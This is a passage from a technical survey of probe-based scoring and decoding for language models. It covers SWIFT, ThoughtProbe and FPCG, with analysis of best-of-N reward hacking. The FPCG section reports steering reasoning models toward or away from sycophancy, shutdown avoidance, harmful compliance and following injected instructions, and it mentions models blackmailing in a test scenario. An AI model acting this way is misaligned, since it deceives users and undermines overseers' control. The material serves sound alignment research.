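A serving program could avoid the extra pass by computing each token's gate and reward during generation, keeping running totals of g × r and g, and discarding the activations. A system built this way does save computation, but someone who runs the research code on saved texts will save much less.

### Results on mathematics

The main tests used three datasets: MATH, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and AQuA-RAT (algebra questions with five options). The generators were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, all small open models from 2024. Guo and colleagues trained a separate SWIFT model for each combination of dataset and generator, using 6,000 questions with eight answers each and holding back a fifth of the data to decide when to stop training. They tested on 500 other questions.

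The first four baselines were Eurus-7B, a reward model designed for reasoning, and three more general ones, Skywork-8B, Starling-7B and Ultra-13B. The expanded paper added two process reward models for mathematics, RLHFlow-8B and Math-Shepherd-7B. The table shows accuracy on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 47.2% with one sample.

| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
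| Ultra-13B | 53.0 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Eurus-7B | 50.8 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| Skywork-8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

At N = 64, the two process reward models scored 49.8% and 49.0%. SWIFT led the best baseline by 9.2 points with this generator, its most favourable on MATH. Its lead at N = 64 was 4.8 points with Llama-3.2-3B and 1.2 points with Ministral-8B, where Skywork reached 61.6%. The abstract reports a 12.7% relative improvement over Eurus on MATH. Averaged over all generators and values of N, SWIFT scored 57.5% and Eurus 51.0%, a difference of 6.5 points.

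SWIFT's 62.6% may be partly luck. With 500 questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 2 points, and the other versions of SWIFT did worse in the same setting. A version without gates scored 57.6%, one that read only four layers scored 60.0%, and versions with four other training losses scored between 54.2% and 58.2%. All of these still beat Skywork's 53.4%, so the advantage looks real, but the usual gap is probably closer to 5 points than 9.

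Three datasets, three generators and three values of N give 27 comparisons of SWIFT with the first four baselines and a fine-tuned version of Eurus. SWIFT was best in 23, tied for first in two and lost two. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, it lost to the fine-tuned Eurus at N = 16, by 89.6% to 90.6%, and tied with it at N = 64. On AQuA-RAT with the same generator, it tied with Skywork at N = 16 and lost at N = 64, by 77.0% to 79.2%. Given the standard error, none of these four results is strong evidence on its own.

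The choice of loss mattered less for SWIFT than for Q-Probe. Guo and colleagues also tried the pairwise loss, which doesn't reward a probe for recognising easy questions. SWIFT averaged 57.0% on MATH with this loss and 57.5% with cross-entropy. The difference may be small because SWIFT has more weights than Q-Probe and had 13 times as many training questions as Q-Probe had programming problems. The amount of data may matter more, because Q-Probe's gap between the losses also shrank on GSM8K, where it had far more training problems.

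### When more candidates make the result worse

With a perfect scorer, accuracy could only rise as N grows. Some of the baselines did the opposite. On AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B gets 56.6% with one sample, and choosing among more of its answers gave these accuracies:

| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Starling-7B | 56.4 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Ultra-13B | 58.4 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
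| Skywork-8B | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| SWIFT | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

At N = 64, Eurus used 64 times the generation compute of a single sample but reached less than half its accuracy, not much above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

The winner's curse can cause this even when the scorer's errors are rare. Suppose a reward model judges 95% of the generator's answers correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 5%, which are wrong. The decoder then returns a wrong answer whenever at least one of the N it samples is from that 5%. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, or on 19% of questions at N = 4, 56% at N = 16 and 96% at N = 64.

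The size of N limits how far selection can move the output away from the model's own distribution. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N output and the original model:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. The formula does not depend on the scorer's quality, so a bad scorer moves the output as far as a good one, but in a worse direction. The paper compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 answers each, and used a separate, larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. All three gave higher scores to their chosen answers as N grew. The conventional Bradley–Terry model gave its choices the highest scores of the three, but the larger model gave those choices the lowest. So a rising score from the selector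 is not evidence that the answers are improving.

A mismatch between the reward model and the task is a more likely cause of the decline than reading text, since Skywork also reads text and improved with N. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus on answers from the same dataset and generator, its scores rose from 48.4%, 34.6% and 27.2% to 71.2%, 71.8% and 71.0%. Math-Shepherd showed a similar decline outside mathematics. On CoinFlip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.4% to 40.4% to 15.2%. The answer is yes or no, so 15.2% is far worse than guessing, and the scorer must have systematically given bad answers higher scores.

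SWIFT had no decline of this kind. Its accuracy on MATH with Llama-3.2-3B fell from 54.6% at N = 16 to 53.6% at N = 64, which is within the noise. But Guo and colleagues stopped at 64, while Yu and colleagues measured their reversal with up to 512 answers. Since SWIFT can still overrate some answers, its accuracy could also peak at some larger N that no one has tested.

### Is the comparison fair?

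SWIFT was trained on questions from the same dataset as the test questions and on answers from the same generator. The original reward models had neither advantage in full, although Eurus's training data did include MATH and GSM8K. To control for this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus on the same 6,000 questions and the same generator's answers, separately for each dataset and generator. The table gives averages over the three generators and three values of N, and it includes three datasets from outside mathematics.

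| Dataset | Eurus-7B | Fine-tuned Eurus | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 50.8 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 46.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 50.8 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

Fine-tuning removed more than half of SWIFT's lead on every dataset except MATH. It removed about four fifths of the lead on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, and nearly all of it on CoinFlip. So most of SWIFT's lead over off-the-shelf Eurus comes from training on the right kind of data, and a text reward model can be trained on such data too. SWIFT still leads by 3 to 8 points on four of the six datasets, with far fewer parameters.

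The control was fairly weak, though. To save resources, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus with a very small LoRA adapter (rank 4). They also trained it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. That excluded questions whose eight answers were all correct or all wrong, and used only two answers from each of the others, while SWIFT trained on all eight. A larger adapter and more pairs might have narrowed the gap further, especially on MATH, where fine-tuning made no difference.

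SWIFT also doesn't test whether the activations need to come from the model that generated the answer. One control would be to have a different language model read the same answers, and train the same two linear maps on its activations. If that worked equally well, the generator's activations would be convenient because they are already computed, but they would hold no special information about the answer. Q-Probe's experiment with GPT-3.5 came close to this control, but GPT-3.5's activations were not available for comparison.

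Guo and colleagues later reduced one of the two advantages by including in their code release a SWIFT model trained on 10,000 samples from DeepScaleR, a separate collection of mathematics problems, for use on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA-RAT. They describe its generalisation across datasets as strong. The training answers still came from a single generator, Ministral-8B, and SWIFT, like any probe, must be retrained for each new generator.

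SWIFT's result tables, like Q-Probe's GSM8K results, don't include a majority vote. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues) lists voting among the standard ways to verify answers, and it would have taken almost no extra compute because the 64 samples were already generated. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of SWIFT's 15-point gain over a single sample on MATH needed a trained scorer.

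### Logits, combined scores and other tasks

Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT on logits, the raw next-token scores, for services that provide these but not the activations. This version averaged 52.8% on MATH, 85.8% on GSM8K and 69.9% on AQuA-RAT, which is 3 to 5 points below the full version. Skywork, with about 7.5 billion parameters, had almost the same averages, at 52.9%, 85.4% and 70.2%.

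Since the unembedding is a linear map, any weighted sum of the logits is also a weighted sum of the entries of the final activation (after the model's last rescaling step). The logit version is therefore roughly a probe on the last layer alone, and its lower accuracy suggests that the earlier layers add useful information. Guo and colleagues tested the logit version only on open models, where all the logits are available. Commercial services that show token probabilities usually show only the top few, so the method would need some adaptation to work with them.

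Guo and colleagues also tried two ways of combining SWIFT with a text reward model. The first rescales each scorer's results to run from 0 to 1 over the N candidates, then averages each candidate's two scores. The second ranks the candidates under each scorer and returns the one whose worse rank is closest to first, so a candidate ranked 3rd and 2nd beats one ranked 1st and 9th.

Combining SWIFT with a reward model helped on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, particularly with many candidates, but gave no clear gain on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead of the reward models. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two scorers catch different errors. That would also explain why the benefit grows with the number of candidates, because under the ranking rule a wrong answer has to rank highly with both scorers to be selected. The combination loses SWIFT's saving in compute.

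Outside mathematics, SWIFT did best on code comprehension, a set of multiple-choice questions about programs. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 47.6% for one sample to 85.0% at N = 64, while the fine-tuned Eurus reached 76.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, accuracy rose from 61.2% for one sample to 83.2% with SWIFT and 78.6% with the fine-tuned Eurus, both at N = 64. Both tasks resemble mathematics in that each question has one correct answer that a program can check, and SWIFT's training depends on labels from such checks.

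## ThoughtProbe: keeping and dropping half-written solutions

Q-Probe and SWIFT score an answer only after the model has finished writing it. *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) uses a linear probe while the solutions are still being written. The model starts several solutions, the probe scores each partial solution, and the model continues only the highest-scoring ones. This avoids using computing time on unpromising solutions, but the probe may have to score a solution from only its first word.

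Wang and Xu tested the method on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-1.5, three small open models from 2023 and 2024. They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such models often answer a mathematics question with just a number, and much of ThoughtProbe's benefit comes from getting them to write out their reasoning.

### Branching at the first token

ThoughtProbe takes its method of producing candidates from Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024). They gave Google's PaLM-2 Large a problem about buying 16 glasses at $5 each, where every second glass costs 60% of that price. Greedy decoding gave $60. They then forced the model to start its response with each of the next nine most probable tokens and continue greedily. Several of these responses also gave $60, but the one that began with the tenth most probable token worked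 through the problem and reached the correct answer, $64.

Ordinary sampling seldom finds such texts because the model is most likely to start with the answer. Branching later tends to help less because a model that has written a wrong number rarely recovers.

A majority vote would have returned $60 in this example. Wang and Zhou instead measured the model's confidence in each answer as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens. It was 0.994 for $64 and at most 0.058 for the texts that gave $60. Their full method, CoT-decoding, adds up the confidence of all the texts that reach the same answer. With ten texts per question, it gave Mistral-7B an accuracy of 25.1% on GSM8K, compared with 9.9% for greedy decoding and 12.9% for a majority vote over ten ordinary samples.

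### The search

ThoughtProbe branches in the same way, but it branches three times and uses a probe's logit instead of the model's confidence. The prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:".

1. The model takes its ten most probable first tokens. The probe scores the activation of each, and the search keeps the best three.
2. From each of these three, the model takes the ten most probable next tokens and extends each one greedily into a segment of 20 tokens. The probe reads the last token of each segment, and the search keeps the best three of every ten, which makes nine.
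3. The model extends each of the nine in the same way, and the search keeps 27.
4. Greedy decoding continues each branch for up to 200 more tokens. The system then adds "Therefore, the answer is" to get the branch's answer.
5. For each distinct answer, the system sums the final scores of the branches that reached it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

Classic beam search would keep three texts in total at each level. The count of 27 comes from the paper's formula for the amount of computation, where the number of branches is the width raised to the power of the depth. It also fits the results better. With Mistral-7B, at least one branch is correct on 85% of GSM8K questions, a rate that would be hard to reach with three branches when the highest-scoring one is right only 28% of the time.

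If every branch runs to its full length, the model generates 10 + 600 + 1,800 + 5,400 = 7,810 tokens per question, about 32 times the 241 tokens in a single greedy answer of the same maximum length. Most of these tokens come from completing the 27 branches after pruning ends.

### What the labels taught the probe

To train the probe, Wang and Xu had Mistral-7B write ten answers to each of a set of GSM8K training questions, and had GPT-4o label each answer as step-by-step or direct. They describe the positive examples as correct step-by-step reasoning, but they told GPT-4o to check only for visible steps, such as intermediate calculations and an explanation before the final answer. A clearly laid-out solution with a wrong result would still count as positive, so the probe mainly detects reasoning style.

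The dataset had 1,245 step-by-step answers, averaging 131.7 tokens, and 1,868 direct answers, averaging 15.8. Wang and Xu gave each token the label of its whole answer. To balance the two classes, they used every fifth token of the step-by-step answers and every token of the direct ones, which gave about 33,000 positive and 30,000 negative activations. They fitted a separate logistic regression at each layer. For Gemma and Phi, they reused the texts Mistral had written but took the activations from the model the probe would guide.

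At the best layers, the probes had an AUC above 0.8 for all three models. Part of that could come from detecting how much text came before an activation. Few direct answers run to 60 tokens, so almost any activation from that far into a text came from a step-by-step answer. Detecting length wouldn't help in the search, where the candidates at each level are normally the same length, so the AUC may overstate how well the probe ranks them.

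Wang and Xu's April 2025 preprint used different labels. Its positive examples were correct answers of more than 30 tokens, and its negative examples were incorrect answers of fewer than 30. The preprint and the published paper still report the same accuracies to two decimal places, except for ThoughtProbe's main result for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, which changed from 40.18% to 38.18%. New labels would normally change most of the figures at least slightly, so it is unclear which labels produced the published results.

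### Do correct solutions score higher?

A style detector could still help find correct answers, because these models are right more often when they write out their steps. It would be more useful if it also separated good reasoning from bad. Wang and Xu plotted the average logit along the text for correct and incorrect step-by-step answers, and the correct ones scored higher.

The pattern held consistently for Gemma-2-2B when the probe read the output of a layer's attention part, but correct answers sometimes scored lower when the probe read hidden states or the output of the feed-forward part. Wang and Xu report similar patterns for the other two models. The probe read hidden states in the search with Mistral-7B, which gave their headline result.

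The averages also mix many questions, so part of the difference may only reflect which questions are easy, as with Q-Probe's squared-error and cross-entropy probes. The search depends on comparing solutions to the same question, but Wang and Xu don't report how often a correct solution outscored an incorrect one in that comparison.

### The argument from Bradley–Terry

Wang and Xu also give a theoretical reason for ranking by logit, which they adapt from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Suppose that every answer x has a true reward r(x), and that preferences between answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose also that each training label records the result of a contest. The answer x meets a random opponent j, and its label is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Then

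P(label 1 | x) = average over opponents j of σ(r(x) − r(j))

Each term in the average rises with r(x), so the average does too. The logit rises with the probability. If a classifier has learned these probabilities exactly, the answer with the higher logit also has the higher reward.

For example, if half of the opponents have a reward of 0 and the other half have a reward of 2, an answer with a reward of 1 wins 50% of its contests and an answer with a reward of 2 wins 69%. The logits of these win rates are 0 and 0.80, which keeps the order but shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.80.

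Sun and colleagues prove a related bound: the logit is at least r(x) − C, where C is the same for every answer. This bound alone doesn't guarantee that an answer with a higher reward has a higher logit. For example, with C = 0, two answers with rewards of 1 and 2 could have logits of 3 and 2. The preprint of *ThoughtProbe* incorrectly derived the ordering from this bound, and the published version replaced that step with the valid argument above.

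The weak point is the assumption about the labels. Sun and colleagues wrote about preference data, where each answer has won or lost a comparison. They tested the idea in more than 12,000 training runs, using simulated preferences and small reward models that took embeddings from Gemma-2B as input. On two of the datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. These results are good evidence for using a classifier's logit as a reward when the labels come from comparisons.

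GPT-4o labeled ThoughtProbe's answers one at a time by checking whether each showed its steps, rather than by comparing answers. Wang and Xu connect these labels to the theorem by defining step-by-step answers as preferred to direct ones. But under that definition, r(x) only measures how strongly an answer has the step-by-step style, and the theorem gives no reason to expect correct reasoning to score higher than incorrect reasoning. Evidence for that has to come from the plots and the accuracy of the search.

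### Results

The published paper compares ThoughtProbe with six other methods. Zero-shot chain of thought adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Tree of thought prompts the model to propose several strategies and then judge which is most promising. Self-consistency samples multiple answers and takes a majority vote. The steering baseline adds a vector to the model's activations as it writes, which is the difference between the average activations of step-by-step and direct answers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

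| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 11.92 | 6.42 | 5.69 |
| Activation steering | 15.48 | 7.38 | 6.65 |
| Self-consistency | 17.13 | 7.59 | 25.02 |
| CoT-decoding | 25.79 | 14.34 | 23.12 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 26.17 | 16.92 | 7.21 |
| Tree of thought | 33.82 | 18.73 | 29.56 |
| ThoughtProbe | 38.18 | 20.62 | 37.38 |

In the paper's table, ThoughtProbe with Mistral-7B leads zero-shot chain of thought by 12.01 points and tree of thought by 4.36. The text instead gives a lead of 14.01 points over the strongest baseline. That figure comes from the preprint, where ThoughtProbe scored 40.18%, the strongest baseline was zero-shot chain of thought, and tree of thought wasn't included. The text also leaves out tree of thought when it gives the leads for the other two models. ThoughtProbe leads tree of thought by 1.89 points with Gemma and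 7.82 with Phi. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about one point, so the lead with Gemma could be due to chance.

The steering baseline allows a rare direct comparison between changing activations and reading them, because both methods use the same kinds of activation and the same layers. With Mistral, steering gained less than 4 points over greedy decoding, while ThoughtProbe gained 26. However, the steered model wrote only one answer per question, and Wang and Xu tried only one steering strength. A vote over several steered answers would have been a fairer baseline.

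Another useful baseline would have combined the step-by-step prompt with a majority vote. The prompt alone more than doubles Mistral's accuracy and takes almost no extra computation. Self-consistency normally relies on such a prompt, but Wang and Xu probably ran it without one, because its 17.13% is much closer to Wang and Zhou's result without the prompt than to zero-shot chain of thought. Much of ThoughtProbe's lead might disappear if all the sampled answers already showed their steps.

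Wang and Xu trained the probes only on GSM8K questions and used them unchanged on four other tasks. Three of these, MultiArith, SVAMP and MAWPS, also consist of arithmetic word problems. With Mistral-7B, ThoughtProbe beat tree of thought on MultiArith by 58.57% to 52.65%, on SVAMP by 61.33% to 59.75% and on MAWPS by 80.64% to 71.69%. Across all models and tasks, it had the highest accuracy in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Phi-1.5 on MultiArith, where zero-shot chain of thought scored 83.88% and ThoughtProbe scored 80.56%.

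ThoughtProbe scored between 54.6% and 56.8% on the fourth task, a set of yes-or-no questions called CoinFlip. This was only a little better than guessing and 1.2 to 2.4 points above tree of thought. The probe transfers well between sets of word problems, where step-by-step answers look similar, but there is little evidence that it helps outside arithmetic.

### How much comes from the probe's final choice?

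ThoughtProbe uses the probe to prune the tree, then uses its scores to choose between the answers that the branches reach. Wang and Xu tried several rules for choosing an answer from the same trees, which shows how much the final scores add. The table again gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Rule for the final answer | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single branch with the highest final score | 27.84 | 11.52 | 21.72 |
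| Summed final scores (the standard rule) | 38.18 | 20.62 | 37.38 |
| Majority vote, ignoring the scores | 39.21 | 19.21 | 36.21 |
| Summed increase ratios | 42.92 | 21.53 | 38.21 |
| Coverage | 85.44 | 79.65 | 84.33 |

The standard rule beats a plain vote over the branches in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and arithmetic dataset, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 points. In the other combination, which uses Mistral-7B, the vote scores a point higher, so the final scores add nothing there and nearly all of the gain over greedy decoding comes from the search.

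In all 12 combinations, returning only the highest-scoring branch, as in best-of-N, scores 7 to 30 points lower than voting. On SVAMP with Gemma-2-2B, it scores 16.82%, compared with 38.53% for greedy decoding. A probe that detected correctness well would not do worse than greedy decoding. This could happen if the probe detects style instead, because once most branches show their steps, the highest score may go to a branch that exaggerates this style.

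Summing the scores avoids most of this damage because several branches have to agree before an answer gets a high total. If the scores are positive and similar, summing them is almost the same as counting votes. But logits can be negative, and a branch with a negative score lowers its answer's total. Suppose three branches reach 60 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, and one branch reaches 64 with a score of 1.2. The totals are 0.3 and 1.2, so the system returns 64, although 60 has more votes and would have a total of 0.9 without its third branch.

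The increase ratio is the share of steps along a branch at which the score went up. It can't be negative, so when the ratios are summed, additional branches never count against an answer. Summed increase ratios did better than final scores in 5 of the 12 combinations, including GSM8K with all three models, although Wang and Xu write that final scores work best. The summed ratios matched or beat the vote in all 12. Their 42.92% with Mistral is the best result in the table, but choosing a rule after seeing the test results tends to make it look better than it is.

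All of these rules select a correct answer far less often than the tree contains one. With Mistral-7B, the tree contains a correct answer to 85.44% of the questions, but ThoughtProbe returns it for fewer than half of those.

It is harder to tell how much the probe contributes through pruning. The vote doesn't use the probe's scores, but those scores have already determined which branches survive to the vote. Wang and Xu don't report the cleanest test, which would be to prune at random and then take a vote. When they ran the search using the layers where the probe classified worst, accuracy with Mistral fell to 13.75%. This suggests that the scores matter, but the test changed both the pruning and the final choice.

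### Width, depth and computing cost

Wang and Xu also varied the size of the tree for Phi-1.5 on GSM8K, keeping one to six branches and using one to six levels. Each branch had 240 tokens, divided equally among the levels. Accuracy rose with the number of branches kept and levelled off at about four. It peaked at three or four levels and declined in deeper trees.

Wang and Xu attribute the decline to deeper searches accumulating errors and exploring irrelevant paths. The probe may also contribute, because each level of the tree selects again for high scores and so gives the probe's mistakes another chance to affect the result. They acknowledge in the preprint's limitations that the probe is trained on labels for whole answers but has to score progress at each step.

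Segments of a fixed length can also end in the middle of a calculation, where the last token may reveal little about the solution. Wang and Xu suggest dividing the text by meaning instead. *HSRM*, which scores finished solutions, reads activations only where a reasoning step appears to end, for example at a blank line.

In tree of thought, the model writes out its judgement of the candidates, so each decision takes far more computation than scoring them with a probe. But ThoughtProbe's tree grows exponentially with depth, and a fourth level would increase the number of branches from 27 to 81. Wang and Xu compare the methods' computation only through formulas, without measured times, and they did not give each method the same amount. At its maximum length, ThoughtProbe generates about three times as many tokens as CoT-decoding with ten texts, so some of its 12-point lead over that method with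 Mistral-7B may come from the additional candidates.

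## Future Probe Controlled Generation: choosing each next sentence by the behaviour it leads to

ThoughtProbe scores half-written solutions with a probe trained on labels for whole answers. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) instead labels each half-written text with how often a certain behaviour follows when the model continues from that point. Its decoder, Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), builds a response one sentence at a time. It samples ten candidates for the next sentence, uses a probe to predict how likely each one is to lead to the behaviour, and keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest prediction.

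The method targets behaviours such as complying with a harmful request, rather than correctness. Kortukov and colleagues tested it on four open reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (DeepSeek-8B), Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B.

### Labels from resampling

Three of the six behaviours are tested with two-option questions, and a program reads the letter the model chose. Myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, wealth seeking means putting personal gain first, and survival instinct means preferring to avoid shutdown. In the other three tests, the model answers freely. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests, and a judge model decides whether the response complies. In SEP, the text the model has to process contains a hidden instruction, and a telltale string in the response reveals that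 the model followed it. The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It includes only posts whose authors the community blamed, and a response counts as sycophantic if it says the author was not in the wrong.

To produce the labels, Kortukov and colleagues took these steps:

1. The model writes ten responses to each prompt.
2. A program splits each response, including the reasoning, into sentences.
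3. The program cuts the response after each sentence, and the model writes ten new completions from there (30 for DeepSeek-8B).
4. The label for that point is the share of completions that show the behaviour.

If seven of ten completions that continue from the third sentence of a response clear the author, that sentence's label is 0.7. If only three of ten do so from the fourth sentence, its label is 0.3, so the fourth sentence has made the behaviour less likely.

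The idea builds on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which traced how the distribution of outcomes changes from token to token. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled from sentence boundaries, as Kortukov and colleagues do.

Small differences in wording can affect what a model does next. DeepSeek-8B began one response to a harmful request with "Okay, so I need to" and another with "Alright, so I need to". It complied 70% of the time after the first opening and 40% after the second. Each figure comes from 30 completions and has a standard error of about 9 points, so part of the gap may be chance.

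Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes among the ten responses. On the others the outcome was mostly settled before the reasoning began, which leaves a selector less to work with. (Ten identical outcomes don't prove that the model never varies, since a behaviour with a 10% chance fails to appear in ten responses 35% of the time.)

### Predicting the frequency from one activation

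The linear probe reads a single activation from the middle layers, at the end of the sentence. Kortukov and colleagues fitted it by logistic regression on responses to 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others. Logistic regression can handle a label y that is a frequency. The cross-entropy loss becomes

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when the prediction p equals y.

A prediction counted as accurate if it fell on the same side of 0.5 as the label. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The average gap between prediction and label was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviours and typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form ones. Some of that error comes from the labels, which are frequencies based on ten completions. When the true probability is 0.5, such a frequency is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect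 probe would show an error of that size.

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one outcome dominates. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b picks the wealth-seeking option only 7.7% of the time, so a probe that always predicted "no" could be right about nine times in ten. In every combination, the probes had a lower average error than always guessing the dataset's mean, but that baseline is lenient for rare behaviours. If a behaviour is certain to follow 8% of the sentences and certain not to follow the rest, always guessing 0.08 gives an average error of 0.15, while always guessing zero gives 0.08.

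As with the earlier probes, these figures pool many prompts, so part of the probe's accuracy may come from detecting which requests the model usually fulfils. Kortukov and colleagues don't report how well the probe ranks candidates that continue the same text, so any evidence that it ranks them well has to come from the steering results.

They also do not test whether a classifier that reads only the text would predict as well. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) makes that comparison on a similar task, predicting from a model's reasoning whether its response to a harmful request will be safe. On SORRY-Bench, a linear probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.1 out of 100, while the best text-based classifier scored 52.0. In a smaller test, a probe trained on 100 examples also beat GPT-4.1 and human annotators. The activations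 therefore seem to contain information about the coming response that is hard to get from the text alone.

### Detecting a behaviour and predicting one

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature in a model's activations. Detection features respond to a behaviour that is already in the text, such as a refusal the model has just written. Prediction features indicate that the behaviour is likely to come later. Researchers often build steering vectors from finished responses with and without a behaviour, and such vectors would mainly capture detection features.

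To separate the two, Kortukov and colleagues trained a second linear probe in the same way, but only on activations from the final answers. They compared both probes on the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning, and on the final answers. For all six behaviours, the probe trained on final answers was much worse at predicting the outcome during the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and almost disappeared in the final answers.

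This is good evidence that a probe trained on finished answers is unsuitable for scoring unfinished reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model represents past and future behaviour differently. The second probe had fewer training examples, and most of its labels were probably close to 0 or 1, because the outcome is usually clear by the final answer. It may therefore give overconfident predictions earlier in the reasoning, even if it ranks the sentences fairly well. An AUC for each part of the reasoning would have been less sensitive to this problem.

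Chan and colleagues found that probes trained on complete reasoning predicted the outcome from early reasoning even better than probes trained specifically for that purpose. This need not conflict with the experiment, because even complete reasoning comes before the response, so the training text did not yet contain the behaviour. The important difference may be whether the training activations come from before or after the behaviour, not how long before.

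Research on steering vectors has found something similar. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran et al., 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the activations used to build the vector. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt, just before the model would begin the behaviour, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors built only from answers that already showed the behaviour succeeded about 20% of the time.

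### The loop

FPCG builds a response one sentence at a time until it is complete. At each step, the model samples ten possible next sentences, and the probe scores the activation at the end of each. The decoder appends the highest-scoring sentence to make the behaviour more likely, or the lowest-scoring one to make it less likely. Unlike ThoughtProbe, FPCG keeps only one text at a time, so it can't return to a candidate it has dropped.

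For the loop, Kortukov and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Its average error was usually only a few hundredths lower. Linear probes would probably steer nearly as well, but the researchers report no steering results with them.

A little probability theory shows how a moderately accurate probe can have a large effect. Let q be the probability that the behaviour will follow from the text so far. Under ordinary sampling, q equals the average of the probabilities after each possible next sentence, so it has no tendency to rise or fall. Suppose that those probabilities are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that their correlation with the probe's scores is r. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten sentences then raises q by about

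1.54 × r × s

on average. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.05, that is less than 0.04 per sentence, but ten sentences would take q from 0.50 to about 0.88.

Having the model write each candidate sentence itself, at the point where it will appear, also helps. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models from blackmail in a test scenario by inserting sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model had resampled at the same point had larger and more consistent effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

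### Steering in both directions

The largest effect was on sycophancy in DeepSeek-8B. Without steering, the model cleared 69.7% of the blamed authors. FPCG reduced this to 13.8% when it kept the lowest-scoring sentences and raised it to 93.9% when it kept the highest-scoring ones. For myopic reward, the same model's rate fell from 46.2% to 5.1% when steered down and rose to 88.9% when steered up. The table shows the percentage rate of each behaviour without steering, with the rates when steered down and up in brackets.

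| Behaviour | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 69.7 (13.8, 93.9) | 69.8 (33.3, 88.0) | 58.5 (43.2, 86.7) | 66.0 (39.8, 88.2) |
| Myopic reward | 46.2 (5.1, 88.9) | 26.3 (4.3, 77.3) | 24.0 (10.3, 60.2) | 18.0 (3.0, 69.0) |
| Wealth seeking | 43.1 (15.1, 81.2) | 13.3 (5.0, 38.7) | 7.7 (6.3, 25.3) | 13.3 (4.3, 32.0) |
| Survival instinct | 47.0 (22.6, 78.1) | 50.3 (33.0, 69.7) | 51.8 (34.7, 63.3) | 41.0 (19.7, 70.0) |
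| Complying with harmful requests | 70.2 (29.0, 89.5) | 48.3 (35.7, 72.3) | 15.7 (3.3, 43.3) | 52.0 (32.3, 65.7) |
| Following injected instructions | 61.6 (28.2, 82.1) | 79.3 (72.7, 87.7) | 85.3 (58.0, 94.0) | 86.0 (77.7, 92.7) |

All 48 changes are in the intended direction, though each rate comes from only 100 prompts and the smallest changes could be due to chance. The two steered rates differ by an average of 67 points for DeepSeek-8B and between 36 and 42 for the other models. DeepSeek-8B gave both outcomes on most prompts in all six tests, so selection could change the outcome more often. Its labels were also less noisy because they came from three times as many completions.

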